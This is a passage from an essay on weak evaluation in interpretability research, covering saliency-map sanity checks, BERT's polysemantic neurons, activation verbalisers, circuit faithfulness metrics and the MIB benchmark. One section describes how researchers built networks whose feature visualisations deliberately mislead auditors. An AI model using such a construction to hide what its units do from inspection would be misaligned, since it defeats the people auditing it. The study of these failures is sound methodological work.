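These arguments show that researchers can't distinguish a right interpretation from a wrong one that looks equally good just by inspecting them. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how often such wrong interpretations occur.

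### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

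In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Each network memorised its training set, reaching over 95% accuracy on it, but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared each network's maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

The simple map described earlier, which shows how much each pixel affects the score, changed substantially and passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. When they applied it to the network trained on shuffled labels, the maps changed but still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as people would expect of a good map.

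Other methods looked better to the eye than they were. One of them multiplies each pixel's value $x_i$ by the effect of that pixel on the score $S$:

$$E_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

After randomisation, the positive and negative values in these maps no longer matched the originals, and the rank correlation between the two fell to about zero. But a person could still make out the bird in the picture, because the formula includes the pixel values $x_i$. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, $x_i$ is zero everywhere in the background, so the map traces the digit whatever the weights are.

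The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in an image without using any network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos observed that people's eyes are drawn to edges, so a map that follows edges will look right regardless of the model. They also cited two user studies. In one, saliency maps didn't help people predict a model's answers, and in the other they helped only weakly.

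*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by showing that the results of randomising the weights depend on the task. The researchers used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. The maps may have changed so little in the original 2018 tests partly because an image with a single object leaves little else to highlight. Those tests therefore give a good reason to distrust a map's appearance, but a weaker reason to reject guided backpropagation altogether.

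Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from a new type of image classifier and found that they changed greatly. The paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. The test does not support that conclusion, because a map of random noise generated from the weights would also change completely and so pass.

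### A neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. For each final-layer neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described a character taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and probably not looked for others.

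To measure how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences, with two people recording whether they saw a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether its sentences were chosen at random or for their high activations.

| Sentences in the set | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
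| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random sentences seldom showed patterns, so the patterns in the neurons' top sentences were not due to chance. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. The neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

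Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to come from a cluster of similar ones. The pattern annotators see in them is a real property of the cluster, but not of the direction. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, and some reported patterns more readily than others. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another recorded 23 in 40.

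Cherry-picking is also easy, even when the sentences are random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, so a researcher who looked through 50 such sets could expect to find about seven that seem to have a pattern, which is more than enough to illustrate a paper.

Some of BERT's directions had a stable meaning. The researchers split each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each group. In a single collection, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups by chance with probability $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$. But 1.9% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance if the collections were independent. The experiment is therefore evidence against interpreting a direction from its top sentences in one dataset,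 but not against looking for meaning in directions. It covers only one model, and the researchers checked its earlier layers only informally.

Later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a large mixed dataset and reported that each set of top passages came from at least two parts of the dataset. This check helps but is weaker than reading the top passages from each part separately, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

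### Feature visualisations that mislead

Leavitt and Morcos recounted an example of how feature visualisation can fail. If a neuron responds to images of random static, optimisation may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the visualisations were deliberately false. They took one unit, or neuron, $F$ that responds to feathers and another, $D$, that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. With a large constant $k$, and with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, their circuit amounts to:

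$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the donut unit. A researcher who visualises $A$ sees a donut, although $A$ responds only to feathers in photographs. When the researchers made this change to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same visualisation without changing that network's accuracy.

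This matters most when an auditor relies on visualisations of a model that someone else built. Networks trained in the usual way don't contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit's class is known, and measured how closely the activations that a visualisation for, say, "cat" produced in earlier layers matched those produced by photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Scores stayed around 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

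A visualisation might show the right parts of a cat in an unnatural style, which could explain low scores in the first few layers. Style is a weaker explanation for low scores in the middle layers, which researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the visualisations do not explain how the network handles natural images.

They also gave a mathematical reason for caution. Visualisation looks for the input $x$ at which a unit's activation $f(x)$ is highest, and this says little about other inputs. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the unit's lowest and highest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range:

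$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of prediction based on the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, another could exist with the same visualisations on which the prediction is at least that far off. The proof doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such misleading units. The researchers recommended using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

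### Fluent descriptions of activations

In newer methods, a language model describes activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced one such method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, but the abstract notes that the descriptions also "read as plausible interpretations".

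NLA descriptions are often wrong in detail. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs released by Anthropic. They had another language model split each description into claims and compare these with the text that produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims, depending on the NLA, had no support in the text or contradicted it. One text gave Jonn Hart as a singer's stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

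A reader might notice that these three names conflict, but would not suspect an invented name that appeared only once. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. People who tried out an NLA could therefore repeatedly find it right about the topic and come to trust its details too.

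Lek and colleagues compared the descriptions with the text, not with the model's computation, so a claim that isn't in the text could still be true of the activation. For instance, the model might have been representing a prediction of what came next. That possibility doesn't explain the three conflicting names well. The figures also depend on which language model judged the claims.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) asks whether descriptions of a model's activations reflect what that model knows. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that the descriptions can instead reflect the knowledge of the model that writes them. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods produce incomplete or hallucinated descriptions. Their alternative reconstructs the original text from the activation and then has a separate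 model answer questions about the reconstructed text, which people can at least inspect.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the problem to people sincerely misreporting why they did something. In both cases, a fluent account accompanies a process, and listeners take the account as a report on that process.

### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

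Leavitt and Morcos thought these failures all occurred because researchers rarely stated falsifiable hypotheses. They showed how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps, using as an example the idea that neurons that respond selectively to some feature are important to a network.

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons. This prediction could turn out to be false, but finding the neurons wouldn't show that they matter. The next version predicts that ablating them will reduce the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts the pattern of damage. If single neurons matter, ablating those that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead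 relies on directions that combine many neurons, ablating such a direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos had reason to doubt the appeal of selective neurons. One team had found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and it became a well-known example. When another team ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. Since other neurons might have compensated, Leavitt and Morcos instead trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons selective for particular classes. The networks performed about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. Networks therefore don't need selective neurons, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

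Leavitt and Morcos asked for less than Casper did, because they would accept a precise causal prediction even if nobody had a practical use for the result. But they also wanted controlled experiments with people for any method meant to inform people.

### In defence of looking

None of these critics wanted researchers to stop looking at their results. Leavitt and Morcos called intuition "an indispensable first step", because researchers need a hypothesis before they can test one. Elhage and colleagues said that the SoLU models were much easier to explore. They read passages and found neurons that few people would have thought to look for. One responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.

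A stronger defence is that some patterns are too specific to arise by chance. Suppose a type of text makes up one passage in a thousand, and all 20 of a neuron's top passages are of that type. The probability of this happening with 20 random passages is $0.001^{20}$, or $10^{-60}$. Even a researcher who had considered millions of possible patterns could safely rule out chance.

Ruling out chance is not enough to establish what a neuron does. The questions about songs that activated BERT's neuron 221 were too specific a pattern to be accidental, yet the neuron responded to quite different sentences in other datasets. Such a pattern shows that the neuron's activity is related to that kind of text in that dataset, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else or that the network uses it to detect such text.

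In the best examples of successful intuition, later tests established that the first impression was right. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The model had only one layer, so they could read the neuron's effect on the output directly from the weights. It made strings of mixed capitals and small letters more likely and ordinary English words less likely, as expected of a neuron that responds to base64. Another team tested a handful of image-classifier neurons that appeared to detect curves, using seven lines of evidence across two papers.

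### Turning inspection into evidence

Researchers should inspect a random sample of features and report its size. This takes little extra work and makes inspection much more informative, because readers can tell typical results from the best ones. Researchers can also estimate the sampling error. If evaluators mark 36 of 60 random neurons (60%) as interpretable, the true share for that model is probably between about 48% and 72%.

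Evaluators should not know which method or model produced the output, and several people should judge each item because their standards differ widely. Elhage and colleagues and Bolukbasi and colleagues used blind ratings, but they rated the outputs themselves. Independent evaluators would be better, since authors know which result they hope for.

The choice of control matters as much as having one. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared neurons only with random sentences, the result of 80% against 14% would have looked like strong evidence that neurons are meaningful. The comparison with random directions removed that impression. For a saliency map, the controls might be a network with random weights and an edge detector. A control should leave out what the researchers claim to have found and keep everything else that could make the result look convincing.

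Researchers should also look beyond the strongest activations, for example at passages that activate the neuron weakly, passages from a second dataset, and passages that fit the proposed pattern but don't activate the neuron. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their evaluators saw this last kind only when one happened to appear in the same snippet as a positive example. A neuron that responded to only some instances of a pattern could therefore look as though it responded to all of them.

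The researchers can then write the interpretation down and have someone use it to predict the neuron's activations on passages that were not used to form it. Language models can now run this test on thousands of features. The label "questions about songs" for neuron 221 would have led to wrong predictions, starting with the first Wikipedia passage that began with a date.

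## Weak quantitative evaluation

A paper can report numbers, compare them with a control and risk a negative result, and still give readers no reason to think its method is useful. One example is *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a study by Hod, Casper and others that Casper later criticised. They wanted to know whether networks contain groups of neurons that specialise in different things. They split each network into clusters of strongly connected neurons and scored the clusters on two proxies, importance and coherence. To get the scores, they ablated clusters and applied feature visualisation to them, then compared the results with those for random groups of neurons. They found evidence that the clusters were specialised.

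This was a real test because the result could have come out the other way, but the researchers did not check whether working with the high-scoring clusters helped anyone learn more about a network.

An evaluation like this can have three faults. The first, which Casper admitted, is that nobody has tested whether the measure is linked to anything useful. The second is that researchers choose their own measure, as Casper and his colleagues did with importance and coherence, so readers cannot compare the result with those of other papers. The third is that the baseline is missing or too easy to beat. Random groups of neurons are a good control because they show what a meaningless grouping scores, but a clustering that beats them may still be worse than a simpler way of grouping neurons.

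### Deletion tests for saliency maps

A common way to score a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks as most important and see how far the classifier's output falls. If the map is right, deleting those pixels should lower the output more than deleting others. The test takes little compute because it only requires running the network again on the altered images.

The trouble is that the network never saw images with holes in them during training. Its accuracy may fall because the deleted pixels mattered, or because the altered image is unlike anything it has learned to handle. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They used a standard classifier that was right about 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each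 image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The retrained networks therefore lost only about a sixth as much accuracy as the original:

$$\frac{76.68 - 63.53}{76.68 - 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

Most of the original drop in accuracy occurred because the altered images were unlike the training images, since the remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them. A researcher who ran the deletion test on a saliency map without also testing a random ranking would have seen accuracy collapse and concluded that the map had identified the important pixels.

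Hooker and colleagues based their own test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this finding. They computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. For each setting, they trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the map, the more accuracy the new networks should lose. As controls they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

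Three widely used methods did no better than the random ranking or the edge detector on any of three image collections. One was the map of how much each pixel affects the score, which had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. A map can therefore depend on the network's weights and still be a poor guide to which pixels carry the information. Averaging 15 noisy versions of a map, a popular way to make it look cleaner, did not help. But two variants, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, though they noticed that deleting the pixels these maps ranked highest tended to remove whole objects.

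### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one the map was meant to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. They argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, it is less safe to conclude that the original network didn't rely on those pixels. When the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until all the copies have been deleted, even if the original network relied on only one of them.

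Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features depend on $z$. All 16 share the noise $\eta$, in proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and each also has its own noise, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. The researchers deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

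Hooker and colleagues concluded that the deletion test, which doesn't retrain the model, had wrongly approved a completely wrong ranking. But a linear model fitted to these data can use the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The original model relies on those features, so its accuracy falls when they are removed, while a retrained model learns to manage without them. The deletion test measures the original model's dependence on features but doesn't separate it from the model's reaction to strange inputs. ROAR shows which features hold information that a new model cannot recover from the rest. An interpretation is usually a claim about the original model, so neither test measures quite the right thing.

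Later researchers found that blurry maps have an advantage in ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a new method scored slightly below two others whose maps were smoother. When the researchers smoothed their own map, it did about as well as the other two. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, though it may reduce noise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A likely reason is that a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing patch.

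The choice of test can also determine whether an evaluation finds differences between methods. Hooker and colleagues tried the reverse of ROAR, keeping the top-ranked pixels, deleting the rest and retraining. The methods' scores then fell in such a narrow range that this equally reasonable test missed most of the differences ROAR had revealed.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits

To score a circuit, researchers do roughly the opposite of a deletion test. They keep the supposedly important parts of the network, ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. A much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure $m$ is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Faithfulness is then a ratio:

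$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the score of the full network, $m(C)$ is the score when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty circuit, where everything is ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit's output favors the right name as strongly as the full network's does, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one.

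The ratio depends on what researchers substitute for the ablated activations. They might use zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from another prompt, such as one in which Mary and John have swapped roles. In the following invented example, a researcher accepts a circuit if its ratio is at least 0.8.

| Replacement (all numbers invented) | Empty circuit | Circuit | Full model | Ratio | Verdict |
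|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.30 | Reject |
| Averages | 0 | 3.4 | 4 | 0.85 | Accept |
| Prompt with the names swapped | −4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.60 | Reject |

The same circuit has a different task in each row. Zeros remove all information from the rest of the model, including any sign that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply that too. Averages preserve whatever is common to all the prompts, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. With the swapped prompt, the rest of the model favours "John", and the circuit has to overcome this. Some researchers also leave out the empty circuit's score and divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which would change the last row's 0.60 to 0.20.

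### How much the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that published faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the model. They identified six choices involved in ablation, including which values to substitute, which word positions to ablate, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only particular connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

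They then retested a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, a small language model, for the Mary-and-John task. Those researchers had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, and it scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's average score also gave a much lower figure than averaging the percentages for each prompt.

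Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can get that large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the denominator is close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the full model.

The choice of replacement changed the empty model's score for another circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With average activations, the empty model named the right sport about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. With activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was never right, because those activations led it to the wrong answer.

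Such disagreements can arise even when researchers know the program a network runs, because they must still decide what counts as part of the task before they can say which circuit is right. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. It is included if the activations are replaced with zeros, because this destroys the position information. An earlier study had taken the circuit defined by zeros as the correct answer and found that three automatic methods failed to recover it fully. But those methods swapped in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues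 defined the correct circuit by the same kind of swap, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The ratio can also exceed 1, so it is not a share, although people often read it as one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in a small model and 0.07 for a circuit in a larger one. The circuit that scores 3.48 probably leaves out parts that hold the full model back, and so misdescribes what the model does.

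### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score shows, at best, that the right parts are in the circuit, not that the researchers have correctly described what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests those descriptions too.

The researcher first states what information each part of the circuit carries, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. Miller and colleagues give the example of a part that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If that is all it does, its activation for 8 should work just as well as its activation for 14, so the researcher swaps them at random and checks whether the model's output stays the same. If the part instead carries the last digit, the swap will disturb any later computation that uses the digit, and the hypothesis fails. An ordinary faithfulness score would be the same for both descriptions,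 because both put the same part in the circuit.

The full procedure makes such swaps inside and outside the circuit, separately for every path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the network, so the full test is often impractical. A model with 12 layers, each made of two blocks that a path can go through or skip, has $2^{24}$ paths, or nearly 17 million.

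Causal scrubbing is also easier to pass with a vague hypothesis. If the hypothesis is only that a part "depends on the whole input", no swaps between different inputs are allowed, so the test can't fail. A pass is worth more when the hypothesis rules out a lot. Casper considered causal scrubbing a highly valuable way to measure how well a hypothesis explains a network. But he warned that some circuits seem to perform a task in isolation and don't perform it inside the full network. By his standard, a successful test is still weak evaluation until someone uses the explanation for something useful.

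### A shared benchmark

If every team chooses its own ablation, task and model, a reader cannot tell which method is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with *MIB*, a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It sets tasks such as the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and school science questions for four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and specifies the alternative prompt from which each replacement activation comes. Anyone can submit a method to a public leaderboard, but the final scores come from private test data, which for the Mary-and-John task contain names that are absent from the public data.

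For circuits, Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help the model do a task, and others wanted every part that affects it, for better or worse. The benchmark has a score for each. Both use $f(C_k)$, the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's connections:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

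A high CPR means that the method finds circuits that perform well at many sizes. A CMD of 0 means that its circuits behave exactly like the full model at every size. Both scores cover many sizes, so researchers cannot improve their result by picking the size that scores best.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit. For this model, they could compute the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives some of the results for the Mary-and-John task.

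| Method | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) | Match with the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Testing each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating each effect, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Estimating each effect, alternative prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Refined estimate, alternative prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

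The refined estimate in the last row did best on average over all the models and tasks. The benchmark shows that the methods clearly differ and that most do far better than random scores, which a set of unrelated papers could not have established. But it always replaces activations with those from the alternative prompt, so methods that make the same replacement have an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. On the known circuit, the version that used averages instead did slightly better. Testing each connection separately gave the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst match with the known circuit. This method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and the comparison covers only one small model. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the true circuit.

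The benchmark's other half tests claims about where a model stores a particular piece of information. Suppose someone claims to have found where a model keeps the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If they replace that part of the activations with its value from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such predictions that are correct. When the information was a city's continent, the best method scored 75% in Llama 3.1, averaged over the layers, while single neurons scored 68% and SAE latents 64%. SAE latents were no better than neurons on the other tasks either. The best method learns its directions by maximising this same score on labelled examples, so its lead is partly due to being tested on its training objective. No method did well on the carried 1. The models may not carry digits, or may store the carried 1 in a form that these methods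 can't find, and the score does not show which.

Later in 2025 a workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, several of which beat the earlier results. No method clearly won for circuits, because the best one depended on the score used. The entry with the best CPR on GPT-2 scored 2.43 on the Mary-and-John task, where circuits that behaved exactly like the model would score 1.

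In the other half of the competition, a new method raised the score for continents from 75% to 83% by allowing nonlinear transformations of the activations. Arad and colleagues warned that such transformations are flexible enough to find almost any information, including information that isn't in the model, and called for more controls. A simpler version without the most flexible part of the method scored 84%, so that part was not responsible for the gain. But the simpler version was also nonlinear, so it remains unclear whether the higher scores reflect better interpretations.

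MIB makes results comparable and includes both random controls and strong competing methods. It deliberately does not test whether higher-scoring methods are more useful, because Mueller and colleagues wanted to learn which methods are best "in general, regardless of downstream application".

### When a weak test is a good filter

The best argument for these tests is that they take little time and money. Practical tasks, such as planting a hidden fault and seeing whether a method helps people find it, take much more of both, so researchers can't run them on every idea. Chen and colleagues accept faithfulness scores as a first check before expensive tests, and say researchers can use the scores more confidently to rule out bad set-ups once someone has linked the scores to the real use.

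A quick test helps researchers find useful methods only if its score is related to usefulness. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 out of 100 new methods are useful, and that the test passes 90% of the useful ones and 30% of the rest. It passes 9 useful methods and 27 others, so the useful share rises from 10% to 25%, and one useful method is lost. If the score is instead unrelated to usefulness and the test passes 30% of both groups, it passes 3 useful methods and 27 others. The useful share stays at 10%, and seven of the ten useful methods are lost.

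Sometimes no experiment is needed to link a test to a use, because the use logically requires what the test measures. For example, a saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised can't show an engineer what the network has learned. Failing ROAR is a weaker reason to reject a method, because a map could correctly mark the pixels that the original network relies on and still fail if a retrained network finds the same information elsewhere.

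A filter is also a poor way to rank the methods that pass it. Researchers can reasonably drop a circuit method with a CMD of 0.70, because it has found little more than random scores would. But if two methods have CMDs of 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is no reason to expect one to be better at finding or fixing a fault.

When the link between a measurement and a practical outcome is an empirical matter, it can be absent even if it seems obvious. Hase and colleagues found no such link between causal tracing results and how well editing a layer works. Using tracing to rule out layers of GPT-J would have discarded many that were just as good to edit.

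## Testing a method on its own training objective

A score is an especially unreliable guide when researchers have trained the method to optimise it, as they had with MIB's best method for locating information. Training would have lowered the loss whether or not a low loss goes with a good explanation, so a good score doesn't show that the result explains the network.

Researchers usually compute the score on data they did not train on. This catches a method that has only memorised its training data, but it doesn't help if the loss measures the wrong thing. Testing on new data is more informative for an image classifier, because the classifier's loss compares its answers with correct labels, which are what its users want. An SAE's loss compares activations with their reconstruction, and includes no information about which concepts the larger network uses.

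Researchers need separate evidence that a lower loss brings a better explanation, unless the loss is exactly what they care about, which was Casper's one exception.

### Saliency-guided training

One of the four papers that Casper checked is a clear case. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, left the saliency method alone and changed how they trained the network. At each training step they computed how much each part of the input $X$ affected the output, masked the parts with the smallest effects to get $\tilde{X}$, and ran the network on both. They then minimised:

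$$\mathcal{L}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss for the label $y$. The second measures how much masking changes the output. The network therefore learns to ignore whatever its saliency map marks as unimportant.

Sufficiency, one of the paper's measures, is how far the network's predicted probability falls when only the words that the map ranks highest are kept, so a lower score is better. The second term already trains for nearly the same thing, because it penalises the network when its output changes without the low-ranked parts. On film reviews, the new training improved the sufficiency of the simplest map from 0.042 to 0.013, while a random ranking of words scored 0.294. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the top-ranked words are removed instead, so a higher score is better. It rose from 0.200 to 0.240, compared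 with 0.056 for a random ranking.

Some of the improvement in sufficiency may come from the network's training on masked inputs rather than from the maps. Hooker and colleagues had shown how much unfamiliar inputs can hurt a network's performance in such tests, and this training made masked inputs familiar. That familiarity can't explain the rise in comprehensiveness, since a network that handles missing words better should lose less performance when the top-ranked words are removed.

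A method can still do badly on a test this close to its training objective. On two other text datasets, the random ranking had better sufficiency than every map, with or without the new training. Ismail and colleagues suggested that reducing a sentence to a few words might distort the result.

The paper also contains a better test, with known answers that did not come from the loss. The researchers built ten artificial datasets of time series, knowing which entries carried information about the label, and measured how precisely the maps picked those entries out. The results were much more mixed than those on the film reviews. In two of the four network architectures, the new training improved the average precision of all six saliency methods. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, it lowered the precision of five of the six.

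### The reconstruction-sparsity curve

SAEs are the main example, because for several years researchers ranked new designs largely by reconstruction error and sparsity, the two things that SAE training controls. They trained each design at several levels of sparsity and plotted its reconstruction error against L0, the number of active latents. If one design's curve lay below another's at every L0, they called it a Pareto improvement, meaning it was better on one measure and no worse on the other. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues claimed such an improvement for their Gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

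A design can improve its curve without finding better directions. Suppose the dictionary already contains exactly the right direction, with length 1, for a feature of strength $a$. The SAE chooses the activation $z$ that minimises the squared error plus the sparsity penalty:

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

So the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the feature's strength, which is called shrinkage, and this leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$ even though the direction is perfect. Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out in June 2024 that a design that avoids shrinkage gets a lower error curve with the same dictionary.

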